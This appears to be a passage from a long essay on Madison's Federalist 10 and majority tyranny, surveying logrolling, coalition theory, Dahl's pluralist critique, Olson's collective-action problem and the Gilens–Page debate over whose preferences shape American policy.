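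Vote trading can also protect a minority. Buchanan and Tullock imagined a proposal to deny southern Democrats free radio time, which might pass in a national referendum if most voters mildly favoured it. They thought it would have no chance in Congress, because the Democrats' supporters would offer votes on other issues to defeat it. This works only when the minority cares more about the issue than the majority does, and so is willing to give up enough on other issues. A minority that cares intensely about keeping an unjust privilege can also trade votes to keep it.

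More interests do not clearly make logrolling harder. With 3 equal groups, there are 3 ways to form the smallest possible majority. With 11 groups there are 462 ways, and with 101 there are about 2 × 10²⁹. A larger society therefore offers far more potential bargains, though each one needs more partners and takes longer to negotiate. Political parties can reduce the negotiating by combining many groups' demands in one programme. Buchanan and Tullock call this implicit logrolling, because a voter may support a party for one promise while disliking the rest.

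### Three groups divide 100 units

The basic difficulty appears even when only three groups, A, B and C, must divide 100 units by majority vote. If someone proposes equal shares, A and B can instead vote to take 50 each and leave C with nothing. They need not dislike C or share any other interest. Any other pair could do the same.

Now C can offer B 60 units and keep 40, which both prefer to the existing division. A then has nothing, so A can offer C an equal split, which leaves B with nothing. This could continue forever, because in any division at least one group has something, and the other two form a majority that can take it and share it. Game theorists say that such a game has an empty core, meaning that for every outcome, some coalition could overturn it.

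The groups may still settle on a division if they look ahead. B might refuse the offer of 60 because it expects to be left with nothing after the next round. For this reason, game theorists often regard the three divisions in which two groups split everything equally as more stable than the others, though only in a weaker sense. Equal sharing among all three is especially fragile, since any two groups can gain by abandoning it.

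Buchanan and Tullock adapted the game in a later chapter, *Majority Rule, Game Theory, and Pareto Optimality*, to show that a majority may gain from a project that makes the society poorer. In their example, with the figures multiplied by 120, each group starts with 40 units and the government taxes away all 120 to repair two roads. The repairs are worth only 100. The two groups that use the roads get 50 each and gain 10 each, while the third loses all 40. Society loses 20 units, but a majority still supports the project. If the groups could make direct payments, the third could pay the other two to leave the roads alone. It would keep some of its 40 units but would still be worse off than when it started.

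### How large will the majority be?

In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), the political scientist William Riker predicted that people form coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger". He called this the size principle. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle* lists his conditions: the participants are rational and have perfect information, one side's gains equal the other's losses, and members can pay one another for support. If 51 of 101 groups are enough to win, admitting a 52nd means sharing the gains with a group whose votes are unnecessary.

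If Riker was right, an exploiting majority would leave out as many people as it could, so its victims would make up nearly half of society. Such a majority would also be fragile, because a coalition of 51 groups out of 101 loses its majority as soon as one group deserts.

Riker's principle has had a mixed reception. Damiani's *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"* (2026) reports that the game theorist Martin Shubik recommended publishing Riker's manuscript but criticized its heavy reliance on games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Oskar Morgenstern, a founder of game theory, advised another publisher to reject it because he thought Riker had misunderstood the theory. Damiani's *The Development of Positive Political Theory* describes the later dispute, in which Robert Butterworth criticized the principle, Kenneth Shepsle replied, and Richard McKelvey wrote a formal proof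 that remained largely unpublished.

Hardin's *Hollow Victory* argued that Riker's proof holds only for a very restricted class of games, and found that votes in the US House of Representatives overwhelmingly violated the principle. Legislators may form larger majorities because many laws benefit most members, or because they want allies for future votes and don't want to exclude people who could later break up their coalition. Hardin's evidence makes it doubtful that legislatures usually divide into a bare majority of exploiters and a large minority of victims. It does not show that large majorities are fair, since a coalition of 90 per cent can still exploit the remaining 10.

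### Do unstable majorities protect today's losers?

The instability of these bargains may itself be a protection, as *Pluralism and Social Choice* (Miller, 1983) argues. Pluralists, who hold that power in a democracy is, or should be, spread among many competing groups, thought that certain patterns of disagreement kept democracies stable. Social choice theorists, who study how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, had found that much the same patterns make majority decisions unstable. Many theorists regarded this instability as a defect, but Miller suggested that it might help the political system last, since today's losers can hope to win tomorrow and so have a reason to keep taking part.

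A small example shows how vote trading produces this instability. Planters want a tobacco subsidy, fishermen want a fishing subsidy, and merchants want neither. The groups are the same size, and two of the three oppose each subsidy. But planters and fishermen each prefer both subsidies to none, so together they can pass both. Merchants and planters would rather have the tobacco subsidy alone than both, and merchants and fishermen would rather have no subsidies than the tobacco subsidy alone. These preferences form a cycle, and whatever the legislature chooses, some majority prefers another option.

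Miller (1992), in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*, proved that when majority preferences form a cycle, every voter is on the winning side of at least one comparison, so nobody is a permanent loser. If a voter lost every comparison, the majority's preferences would be the exact reverse of that voter's ranking. If voters rank options consistently, that ranking has no cycles and neither does its reverse, so the majority's preferences could not form a cycle.

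That guarantee offers limited protection, because a group could win a comparison between two minor options and still lose everything in the final decision. Miller himself doubted that counting a voter's wins across every possible comparison meant much politically, because the final choice matters more.

A better reason for optimism is that groups in a varied society often belong to different majorities on different issues, so "the majority" is not a fixed set of people. Suppose ten issues each divide citizens 60 to 40, and that a citizen's side on one issue is unrelated to his side on the others. Only about one citizen in 10,000 will lose on all ten. But if the same 60 per cent vote together every time, the other 40 per cent will lose on all ten. The number of issues is the same in both cases, but the divisions cut across one another only in the first. *Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller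 2015) gives an example with five voters and three issues in which no voter is on the majority side of all three.

McGann (2004) argues in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority* that simple majority rule protects the worst-off minority better than any rule that requires more votes, because majorities are unstable. In a legislature of 100, a group of 20 that suffers under a bad law needs 31 allies to repeal it by simple majority, but 47 if repeal requires 67 votes. But the higher threshold would have made the law harder to pass too. McGann's argument is therefore more convincing when the injustice already exists, or when changing circumstances make an old law harmful, than when a minority is well off and fears new laws.

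Madison would have had reservations about this defence, since a society where coalitions take turns exploiting one another would have the same unstable laws that he disliked in the states. Repeal may also come too late, because some harms, such as executions, cannot be reversed the way a tax can be refunded.

More importantly, Miller's protection works only if the winners will bargain with the losers. In the division game, suppose A and B belong to the same religion, and each values governing with the other, rather than with C, as much as an extra 60 units. If they split the 100 units equally, the coalition is worth 110 to each of them, so neither would leave even if C offered all 100 units. The coalition is stable, and C loses every time. A group without votes, such as people held in slavery, cannot even make an offer. An oppressive majority can form through logrolling without a common motive,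 but a common motive may make it last.

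## What did Dahl and other pluralists find wrong with the argument?

Few of Madison's contemporaries disputed his argument for the extended republic, because few noticed it. In *Madison's Audience* (1999), the legal scholar Larry Kramer concluded that it played essentially no role in shaping or ratifying the Constitution. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Madison's Futile Argument*, which summarises Kramer's article, only George Washington knew of the theory before the Convention met. Madison, a poor speaker with a weak voice, presented it to the Convention several times, but the other delegates ignored it and rejected every proposal he based on it, including the national veto over state laws. At least one delegate, Hamilton, understood the theory well enough to object to it, but he did so in private notes on "Maddisons Theory".

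Federalist 10 did not reach many readers either. Raphael's *The Federalist #10 and #51* (2013) reports that only one newspaper outside New York State reprinted it, while six reprinted Hamilton's next essay, on the commercial benefits of the Constitution. No newspaper outside New York City reprinted Federalist 51, and eight states had ratified by the time it appeared in a bound volume in May 1788. When opponents at the state conventions said that a republic had to be small, supporters usually replied by pointing to representation or to the failures of confederacies. Randolph's remark in Virginia that sects keep one another in order was a partial exception.

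Charles Beard made Federalist No. 10 the "central exhibit" in his case against the framers, as Weiner puts it in *After Federalist No. 10*. Beard's *An Economic Interpretation of the Constitution of the United States* (1913) relied on the passage in which Madison calls unequal property the most common source of faction. As The Dispatch summarises this reading, rich creditors wanted a national government that could repay the debt from the Revolutionary War. Beard's claim was about the framers' motives and did not settle whether a large republic restrains majorities.

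By the middle of the century, pluralists had adopted the essay for a different purpose. They agreed with Madison that a free society always contains competing groups. But Madison wanted many interests so that none could capture the government, while pluralists tended to see bargaining among interests as a good way for a democracy to make policy. One of them, the political scientist Robert Dahl, examined Madison's reasoning in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956) and found much of it faulty.

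### Madison's theory as a set of hypotheses

Dahl admired *Federalist* 10, which he thought might be the most compactly logical piece of political theory any American had written. He restated Madison's views as numbered definitions and hypotheses, supplying assumptions where Madison had left them unstated. He warned that he was examining a style of argument rather than reproducing Madison's exact words. The resulting "Madisonian" theory draws on several *Federalist* essays and on other framers. Dahl also admitted that treating Madison as a theorist was a little unfair, because Madison was a politician writing to win a debate.

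The theory starts from the hypothesis that any individual or group will tyrannize over others "if unrestrained by external checks". An external check is a reward or penalty, or the expectation of one, that comes from someone else. Tyranny is "every severe deprivation of a natural right". It follows that a majority and a minority will each tyrannize over the other if unchecked. The goal is a republic without tyranny, which requires that no person or group hold all legislative, executive and judicial power and that factions not get their way.

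The hypotheses about size and diversity explain how to meet the condition about factions. They restate the argument of Federalist 10 as a prediction that a majority faction is less likely to exist, or to act as a unit, in a large and diverse electorate. One could test this prediction by counting the majority factions in electorates of different sizes.

Dahl noted that the starting hypothesis is also an empirical claim. Madison supported it with examples from Greece and Rome and with psychological assumptions common at the time. Benjamin Franklin, for instance, told the Convention that ambition and avarice, the love of power and of money, have a powerful influence on human affairs. Such evidence shows that unchecked groups sometimes oppress others, but the hypothesis is that they always will. A weaker claim would have been enough for Madison, since a country can reasonably guard against a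 danger that is only likely.

### Who decides what counts as tyranny?

Dahl regarded the lack of an agreed definition of natural rights as one of the theory's central difficulties. Madison's contemporaries agreed about these rights only in the abstract, and nobody had given satisfactory criteria for how far a government could limit a right before becoming tyrannical. Without such criteria, it is hard to recognise majority factions, and therefore to count them.

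This problem already arose with paper money, since calling Rhode Island's Country Party a faction assumes that creditors had a right to sound money. If each person may define his own rights, almost every law is tyrannical to someone. If the majority defines them, it will seldom decide that it has violated them, so almost nothing will count as majority tyranny. If a court or some other small body defines them, the majority has to accept a minority's opinion of what is just.

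Carey replies that Madison believed in objective standards of justice, independent of what a majority thinks at any given moment. In his view, critics who deny that such standards exist have rejected Madison's premises without answering his argument. But even if objective rights exist, people still need a way to identify them when they disagree, and Madison did not provide one. This difficulty is less serious in extreme cases, such as a majority imprisoning members of a sect for worshipping. Most people would agree that this deprives them of a right, so one can at least test the hypothesis about size on such cases.

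### Are constitutional checks necessary?

In Federalist 47, Madison called the accumulation of all powers in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny". If that is what tyranny means, then separating the powers prevents it by definition, and no evidence could count for or against the policy. Dahl therefore recast the definition as an argument that accumulating all powers leads to tyranny because it removes external checks, and groups without external checks tyrannize.

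The first step is the weak one. Dahl defines an external check as any penalty that other people can impose, so a legislature with all three powers might still fear losing an election or provoking strikes and resistance. Britain is only a partial test because its courts are independent, but the same parliamentary majority normally controls both legislation and the executive, and few people would call its government a tyranny.

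Dahl thought that social conditions mattered more than constitutional ones. Wikisum's *Dahl*, an anonymous set of graduate students' notes, quotes his claim that no constitution can prevent tyranny without "certain social prerequisites". The most important was a consensus on basic values, which rules out most objectionable policies before politicians start to argue. He found it more plausible that a democratic society had preserved the American constitution than that the constitution had kept the society democratic. He did not expect democratic government to cope where two large groups hold intense and opposite beliefs, as before the Civil War.

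This criticism applies to the separation of powers more than to Federalist 10. As Weiner points out, Madison announces his remedy for faction at the end of that essay without having mentioned any feature of the proposed Constitution. He relies on variety and distance, which are social conditions too. Dahl and Madison therefore agree more than Dahl's criticism suggests, although Madison hoped that citizens would want things too different to combine against anyone, and Dahl hoped that they would agree on rules that protect everyone. A country could have both, but neither is reliable alone. If most citizens shared a low opinion of some minority, for example, their consensus would make oppression more likely, even if they had very different occupations.

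### Does size block just majorities too?

Dahl's most serious objection to Federalist 10 was that "no modern Madison" had shown that the obstacles in a varied society stop only bad majorities. For example, if most people in a large country want to abolish imprisonment for debt, the obstacles that would have made the law harder to pass now make it harder to repeal. This objection applies especially to the stronger claim in Federalist 51.

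The Constitutionalist's *Federalist 10 and the Search for Common Ground*, which quotes Dahl's objection, says that Madison only observes that the natural conditions of a large republic make it hard for majority factions to form or prevail, and that he never actively breaks up a majority. That may clear Madison of trying to frustrate majorities, but it does not answer Dahl, because an obstacle hinders a just majority equally whether it is natural or deliberate. Madison was also urging thirteen states to form one large republic, so its size was partly a choice.

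Carey gives a better reply in an essay that first appeared in 1976. He asks why a republic's size should obstruct only factious majorities. He answers that uninvolved legislators act as the jury described earlier, whose members change from one question to the next. Each side has to win over people who gain nothing from its victory, so Carey expects the debate to focus on a proposal's merits and long-term effects.

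Suppose 10 members of a legislature of 100 would gain from a proposal, 5 would lose and 85 have no stake in it. If the 85 vote on the merits, a fair proposal passes by 95 to 5 and an unfair one fails by 90 to 10. The 95 don't need a shared interest to vote together, so the variety of their interests does not prevent them from forming a majority, and Carey answers Dahl's objection in cases like this.

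But the 85 may not behave like jurors. A jury has to hear the evidence and reach a verdict, while a legislator can ignore a question that doesn't affect his voters. If all 85 stay away, the proposal passes 10 to 5 whether it is fair or not. If they trade their votes for favours, its fairness may not matter either. Carey and Dahl both start from the fact that most people have no stake in most political questions. Carey expects these people to judge between the interested parties, while Dahl expects many of them to be apathetic and leave the decision to the groups that care.

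Some questions also arouse the whole community, leaving few neutral members to decide them. Carey considers two kinds. If everyone has the same stake, as in a foreign attack, he thinks the majority is unlikely to be factious. If rival sects each want to impose their own religion, he thinks they are too divided to act. But he does not deal with a question that splits the whole country 60 to 40, as a dispute about debts or taxes might. The country's size could then obstruct the 60 per cent whether or not their cause was just.

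Carey also set the condition that the government must remain relatively passive. He thought that the United States had failed to meet it since the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's economic programmes of the 1930s. He believed that prosperity had hidden the damage because most groups had gained something, and that the real conflict would begin when resources became scarce.

This condition weakens Carey's reply to Dahl. If the government has to stay passive for the jury to work, a majority that wants public schools or old-age pensions, which require an active government, has to be disappointed even if its cause is just. Carey would probably deny that it is just, since he thinks long-range programmes necessarily favour some interests over others, and he regards the pursuit of economic equality as close to faction. But someone who thinks the existing distribution of property is unjust could say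 that a passive government also favours some interests over others. Carey's reply is therefore most likely to convince people who already share his view of what governments should do.

### Does the theory give minorities a veto?

Dahl described the Madisonian theory as an attempted compromise between the power of majorities and minorities. If an unchecked majority is dangerous, a minority needs a way to stop it. But under the same theory, minorities will also tyrannize if they can, and the power to block a law can keep an oppressive practice in place. A veto that lets slaveholders prevent abolition, for example, protects a minority at the expense of the people it enslaves.

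Dahl found that the framers worried much less about tyranny by a minority than about tyranny by a majority, though they accepted in principle that the two are equally bad. They feared the legislature, which they expected the majority to control. They distrusted the executive less deeply, and expected it to be the stronghold of the rich and powerful. Dahl remarks that this expectation turned out to be wrong.

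Constitutional vetoes may also protect the wrong minorities. If most people mildly favour a law and a few would suffer badly from it, there is a case for letting the few win. But equal representation in the Senate gives extra weight to everyone in a less populous state, including people who hardly care about the law, and no extra weight to people in a populous state who would suffer badly from it. According to Wikisum, Dahl concluded that neither the Senate, judicial review, nor any other constitutional or procedural rule can solve this problem. Six years later, Buchanan and Tullock argued that vote trading partly solves it.

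Federalist 10 does not give anyone a veto. Weiner (2013) argues that Madison thought a majority faction, if one formed, was still entitled to rule. His main evidence is the Missouri Compromise of 1820, in which Congress admitted Missouri as a slave state and restricted slavery in other western territory. Madison believed the compromise was factious but defended its legitimacy. Kramer (2007), in *The Interest of the Man*, rejects the common picture of Madison as frightened of popular politics and reads him as a theorist of deliberative democracy. If Weiner and Kramer are right, Dahl's charge is fairer to the constitutional system that people call Madisonian than to Madison himself.

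### Government by minorities

Dahl's alternative was the theory of polyarchy, which Krouse (1982) explains in *Polyarchy & Participation*. Dahl listed eight conditions that would fully achieve the democratic ideals of popular sovereignty, political equality and majority rule. For example, everyone would vote, all votes would have equal weight, all voters would have the same information and officials would carry out the decisions. Dahl thought that no country met all eight and that probably none could. He therefore treated each condition as a scale and used "polyarchy" for any system that reached a minimum level on the scales.

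Dahl argued that a polyarchy differs from a dictatorship in that its politicians face elections and compete continuously for support. In his view, this increases the number and variety of minorities whose wishes leaders have to consider, but it does not produce majority rule. He therefore saw the contrast as one between government by a minority and "government by minorities".

The price of milk shows why majorities might seldom decide policy. If a government sets the price, dairy farmers and large dairies will follow the decision closely, but most voters will have no settled opinion, so there is no majority for the government to obey. The party that wins an election has a majority, or close to one, but people voted for it for many reasons, so its victory does not show that most of them support its policy on milk.

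If Dahl was right, Madison was worrying about the less common danger. Majorities that seldom decide policy will seldom use it to oppress anyone, and active minorities that nobody bothers to resist may do more harm. Still, a majority may well form on the questions where oppression would be worst, because people who have no opinion about milk policy may have strong opinions about religion or race.

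Dahl thought it very likely that an "active and legitimate" group in American politics could make itself heard at some stage of a decision. This may not cover a group that the law bars from voting or that violence keeps from organising, since such a group may not be active and its neighbours may not consider it legitimate. Even a group that is heard may go unprotected, because legislators can listen to it and then vote against it.

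Critics called polyarchy an elite theory of democracy. Dahl believed polyarchy needs a consensus on democratic rules and a certain amount of political activity, and he feared that too much activity could damage the consensus. He cited evidence that poorer Americans were less active and more authoritarian, so polyarchy might decline if many of them suddenly became active. Krouse asks why Dahl relied on their passivity when political education, partly through taking part in politics, might have changed their attitudes.

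Dahl replied to his critics that he had described existing democracies without giving up the ideal of a fuller one. Krouse thinks the critics were largely right about the early work, in which Dahl had moved from describing these democracies to approving of them, but that he later broke with this position and favoured more participation. Dahl's early theory resembles the Madisonian theory he criticised in that both rely on most people failing to act together. *Robert Dahl, A Preface to Democratic Theory*, a handbook chapter on the book, argues that the resemblance is deeper, and that Dahl's theory takes its moral basis from the Madisonian system he rejected, since both aim to keep anyone from holding unchecked power.

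### Madison's change of mind

Almost fifty years later, in *James Madison* (2005), Dahl argued that experience of the new government had led Madison to reject some of what he wrote in *The Federalist*. Madison came to believe that the greatest threat in the American republic came from a minority, and that the majority had to organise a political party to protect its rights. He also thought that majorities would be less dangerous to property if most citizens owned some, which was feasible in America. Above all, he insisted that majorities must be allowed to prevail.

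Madison's change of mind about parties is the hardest to reconcile with Federalist 10, because a national party makes it easier for a majority to act together. It shows scattered citizens that others agree with them and gives them candidates to support. Madison had come to want the majority to overcome obstacles he once welcomed. This partly answers Dahl's 1956 complaint, because a party can help a just majority act together across a large country, though it can do the same for an unjust one.

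The proposal to spread property also departs from the essay, because it addresses a cause of faction and not only its effects. A majority that owns property has less reason to attack ownership. But spreading property would do little about quarrels over religion.

Madison's fear of minorities was not entirely new, since his letter to Jefferson in October 1787 had already mentioned the danger from oppressive officials.

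Dahl still found three serious flaws in Madison's later views. Madison's idea of basic rights left out women, African Americans and American Indians, who together made up more than half of all adults. He had supported the clause that gave slave states extra representatives for three-fifths of the people they enslaved. And Dahl thought experience had contradicted Madison's conjecture that a larger republic has less to fear from factionalism. A test of Federalist 10 can be narrower than that last criticism, because a country can have many quarrelling factions without any majority oppressing a minority. But someone who looked only for majority factions among voters would miss the worst oppression in Madison's America, since most of its victims could not vote.

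## Does the argument overlook small, well-organised factions?

Madison deals with minority factions in two sentences of Federalist 10. He writes that the majority can defeat a minority "by regular vote", so the minority cannot "execute and mask its violence under the forms of the Constitution".

This step assumes that people notice when a measure harms them, which is easy if it takes their land and hard if it adds a penny to the price of sugar. It also assumes that they care enough to act, and that enough of them act together for legislators to fear losing votes. Otherwise, a measure that benefits a few can pass by regular vote. These conditions are much the same as the common motive and concert that a large republic is supposed to deny to an oppressive majority, so Madison needs majorities to have both when they defend themselves but not when they try to oppress others.

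### The pluralist defence

In *The Governmental Process* (1951), the political scientist David Truman tried to explain how this could happen, partly by pointing to overlapping memberships. A steelworker may belong to a union, a church and a parents' association, and if the union demands something that would damage the schools, some of its members will object. Its leaders then have to moderate the demand to keep the union together.

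Truman also thought that unorganised people could restrain organised ones. People who share an interest will organise if somebody disturbs that interest badly enough, and politicians who expect this will avoid provoking them. Among these potential groups, he gave most weight to the very large one made up of everybody who expects politics to follow certain rules of fair play.

Overlapping memberships restrain a group only if its members' other ties conflict with its aims. The owners of five steel firms may belong to the same clubs and churches, which would make them more united. Truman's second claim is hard to test, because when nobody organises, politicians may be respecting the potential group or may be able to ignore it safely.

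Dahl looked for direct evidence in New Haven, Connecticut, a city of about 150,000 people, and published the results in *Who Governs?* (1961). Other researchers had asked well-informed residents of a city to name its most powerful people, and had concluded that a business elite was in charge. Dahl thought this method measured only reputation. He studied decisions in three areas (urban redevelopment, the public schools and party nominations for mayor), using interviews and records to work out who had proposed the measures that succeeded and who had blocked the ones that failed.

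Dahl found that different people were influential in each area. Very few had succeeded in more than one, and those few were public officials. Business leaders sat on a commission that reviewed the redevelopment plans, but he concluded that it had never seriously altered the mayor's proposals. New Haven's residents had very unequal resources, but someone with a lot of money might have few votes or little popularity. Most people also had much more influence than they used.

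In one episode, a developer began putting up prefabricated metal houses in a working-class neighbourhood whose residents usually ignored city politics. The residents organised, stopped the project and then lost interest in politics again, just as Truman would have predicted. But the houses were a visible threat to a few streets, so the episode is weak evidence of whether people would organise against a burden spread thinly over a whole city.

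### Who takes part, and what gets discussed

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider thought pluralists had overlooked who belongs to interest groups. In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), he wrote that in the pluralist heaven "the heavenly chorus sings with a strong upper-class accent", and he guessed that about 90 per cent of people could not get into the pressure system. Roughly two-thirds of the organisations in an official index of lobbyists from the late 1940s represented business.

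Schattschneider also argued that the result of a conflict depends on how many bystanders join it. The stronger side wants to keep the dispute private, while the weaker side has reason to involve the public. Any dispute in a large republic has many bystanders, and Carey hoped that their representatives would judge it like a jury. But Schattschneider thought that somebody first has to bring the bystanders in, and that this was mainly the work of political parties.

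In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected to Dahl's method, arguing that people exercise power both by winning decisions and by keeping threatening issues from coming up for decision. Someone with a grievance may stay silent because he expects to lose or to suffer for complaining, and a researcher who studies only decisions will miss this. Bachrach and Baratz also questioned Dahl's choice of issues, since many of New Haven's richest families lived in the suburbs or used private schools, and had little reason to fight over the city's public schools.

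Pluralists asked how anyone could study a decision that nobody had made. Matthew Crenson answered in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) by comparing similar cities. East Chicago and Gary, neighbouring steel towns in Indiana, both had filthy air. East Chicago, which had several large employers, passed a law against air pollution in 1949. Gary, which depended on U.S. Steel, did not pass one until 1962, although the company had said little in public. Crenson thought the company's reputation for power had been enough to discourage action. A comparison of two cities is weak evidence, but it partly supports Madison, because the town with more varied employers acted sooner.

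### Why a million people can lose to five firms

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a large group may fail to defend itself even when all its members know what is happening and agree about it. Suppose a tariff on imported steel would be worth $1 million to each of five steel firms and would cost a million customers $5 each. A lobbying campaign for or against the tariff costs $500,000.

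Any of the five firms would gain even if it paid for the whole campaign itself, because it would spend $500,000 to get $1 million. If the five split the cost equally, each pays only $100,000. They may argue over the shares, but they can easily see who has paid.

The customers have just as much at stake in total. If each gave 50 cents, they could pay for the campaign against the tariff and save $5 each. But one customer's 50 cents makes no noticeable difference. If enough others pay, she saves $5 without contributing, and if they don't, her 50 cents is wasted. Either way, she is better off keeping her money, and the same is true for every other customer. Even if she could defeat the tariff alone, saving $5 would not be worth an afternoon of her time.

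Truman had expected people with a shared interest to organise once that interest was threatened. Olson concluded that only small groups do so reliably. Large groups need to compel people to join, as some unions do, or offer benefits that non-members cannot get, such as cheap insurance or a professional journal. They can then use members' fees to lobby, but because people join for the benefits, an equally large group with none to offer may have no lobby.

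Schattschneider had already seen something similar when Congress rewrote the tariff in 1929 and 1930. In *Politics, Pressures and the Tariff* (1935), he reported that industries seeking protection crowded the hearings, while those who would pay the higher prices mostly stayed away. In a tacit form of logrolling, producers also tended not to oppose one another's tariffs as long as they got their own.

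But Olson's theory predicts too little collective action. Millions of people vote, give to environmental charities or march for civil rights, although one person's contribution is unlikely to matter. They may act out of duty, anger or enjoyment. Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell, in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), added that a larger group is more likely to contain a few people who are rich or committed enough to act for everyone. A few people can do this most easily when the cost of acting doesn't grow with the number who benefit. For example, one wealthy opponent of tariffs could pay for the customers' campaign, however many customers there are.

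### Does a larger republic make this worse?

Suppose the country grows to 10 million customers but still has five steel firms. If the tariff still costs each customer $5, it is now worth $10 million to each firm. The firms can spend ten times as much on lobbying, while each customer has no more reason to resist than before. If instead the tariff is still worth $5 million in total, each customer loses 50 cents and is even less likely to notice.

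The result changes if the number of firms grows too. If fifty firms would gain $1 million each and a campaign now costs $5 million, no firm would pay for it alone, so the industry has its own free-rider problem. A larger republic therefore favours a minority that stays compact as the country grows, such as an industry with a few dominant firms, but may hinder one that grows with the population, such as farmers.

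The other obstacles Madison describes also affect small groups less. Five executives can meet in one room, already know they want the same thing, and have few accomplices who might betray them.

The best reply for Madison is that a large and varied country also contains small groups with opposing interests. Carmakers buy a lot of steel, so a few of them might each lose enough to lobby against the tariff, and ordinary customers would benefit without doing anything. But the steel firms could offer to support a tariff on imported cars, and customers would then pay for both tariffs.

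### Whose opinions predict American policy?

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page made the best-known attempt to measure who gets their way, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking Americans whether they favoured a proposed change in national policy. For each proposal, they estimated support among people at the 50th income percentile, whom they called average citizens, and at the 90th, whom they called economic elites. They also recorded the positions of 43 prominent interest groups and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

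The table gives their main estimates, which Bashir (2015) reprints. A higher number means that a group's support is more strongly associated with a policy's adoption.

| Whose preferences | Estimate when considered alone | Estimate when all three are considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Considered alone, the average citizen's opinion predicts policy fairly well, but it adds almost nothing once the model includes the preferences of affluent citizens and organised interests. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence" and get what they want mainly when the affluent or organised interests want it too. Newspapers reported that America was an oligarchy, but Gilens and Page had not used that word for their finding.

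One reply is that the middle and the affluent seldom disagree. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of both groups were on the same side of 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals, or 90 per cent. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times. The affluent did better at changing policy, as the government adopted 37 per cent of the changes that only the affluent favoured and 26 per cent of those that only the middle favoured. Most of the middle's wins came when proposals it opposed failed, and most proposals fail anyway.

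Gilens partly answered this kind of reply in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, a response to an earlier article by the political scientist Peter Enns. He distinguished influencing policy from agreeing with it. The win rates show how often each group got the policy it wanted, and they would look much the same if officials listened only to the affluent and the two groups usually agreed.

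The high level of agreement also makes influence hard to measure. The two groups' support has a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall exactly together. Gilens and Page attributed part of this to survey errors that affected both groups, and adjusted the correlation to 0.78. Bashir used a simulation to argue that their method could easily miss substantial influence by average citizens. Gilens replied that the simulation had discarded about 95 per cent of the datasets it generated, and that without this and another mistake the method would miss such influence less than 1 per cent of the time. His reply is convincing about the simulation, but it doesn't show that he and Page had estimated the survey errors correctly.

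### The newest challenge

Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, shows that the estimate is very sensitive to that correction, and that nobody can know the true size of the error. He also criticises another method, which Gilens had used in earlier work and which seemed to confirm the result. Gilens had looked only at proposals where the support of two income groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. This seems sensible, but it can hide a group's influence. Four invented proposals show how:

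| Proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| D | 60% | 40% | 50% |

I built these numbers from a rule that gives both groups equal influence.

The chance of adoption is the average of the two groups' support, plus 20 points if the affluent like the proposal more than the poor do. The chance rises with the poor's support when A is compared only with B, and C only with D. This pattern disappears across all four proposals, where the chance is 50 per cent at 20 per cent support among the poor, averages 50 per cent at 40, and is 50 per cent at 60, so support among the affluent seems to decide everything. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined.

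Enns found the same thing in simulations based on Gilens's data. When he gave the poor and the affluent equal influence, Gilens's method produced estimates of about zero for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, very close to the 0.02 and 0.46 that Gilens had reported. Correcting for the paradox made the two estimates nearly equal. But they were also nearly equal when Enns simulated a government that ignored the poor. The invented proposals have the same ambiguity, because a government that looked only at support among the affluent and added 10 points would produce the same chances. Enns therefore concludes that these data can't show which income group the government responds to.

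As with the 20-point bonus in the example, real proposals that the affluent liked more than the poor did were more likely to pass, even at the same level of support. Enns doubts that this is an advantage for the affluent, because the pattern also held for proposals that most of them opposed, such as cutting Medicare in 1986. He suggests that large corporations, billionaires or politicians themselves may have wanted those changes. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires ...”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked him whether the political conclusion was so wrong, since influence surely rises a lot between the 90th percentile and the very top. Enns agreed that it probably does, but said a study of the 90th percentile cannot show it.

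### What this means for compact minorities

The dispute about the 90th percentile matters less to Madison's argument than it may seem. Enns points out that a family at that level earned about $155,000 in 2022, roughly the combined pay of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. Tens of millions of Americans are at least that well off, so they have the same trouble organising as any other large group. The results for interest groups are a better test of Olson's theory.

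Enns compared the whole public with organised groups and found that all of them predicted policy. On a common scale, his estimates were 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-based groups such as unions and the National Rifle Association. The public's views and the business groups' positions were almost unrelated, so their effects are easier to separate than those of two income groups. The public seems to matter, as Madison expected, but so do the minorities he thought it would outvote. Bashir notes that a single business group had about as much influence as a single mass-based one, and that business groups had more influence overall because the study included more of them. That would fit Schattschneider's complaint, though Gilens and Page had added some of those business groups themselves.

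Branham and colleagues' figures also bear directly on the "regular vote". Majorities of poor, middle-income and affluent people all opposed 546 of the proposals, but the government still adopted 24 per cent of them. All three groups favoured 881, and it adopted only 40 per cent. Some of these opinions were probably weak or poorly informed, and officials may sometimes have had good reasons to ignore them. Even so, broad majorities often failed to block proposals they opposed, and failed more often to get the ones they favoured adopted.

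Not every such failure is a loss for justice. Gilens writes in *Economic Inequality and Political Power* (The Monkey Cage, 2012) that policy reflecting all Americans' preferences more equally would include higher unemployment benefits and stricter regulation of business, but also more prayer in public life and less access to abortion. Madison might have been glad that the majority did not get its way on prayer. Such policy would also include more protection from foreign trade, so some of the customers in Olson's example might support the tariff that costs them money.

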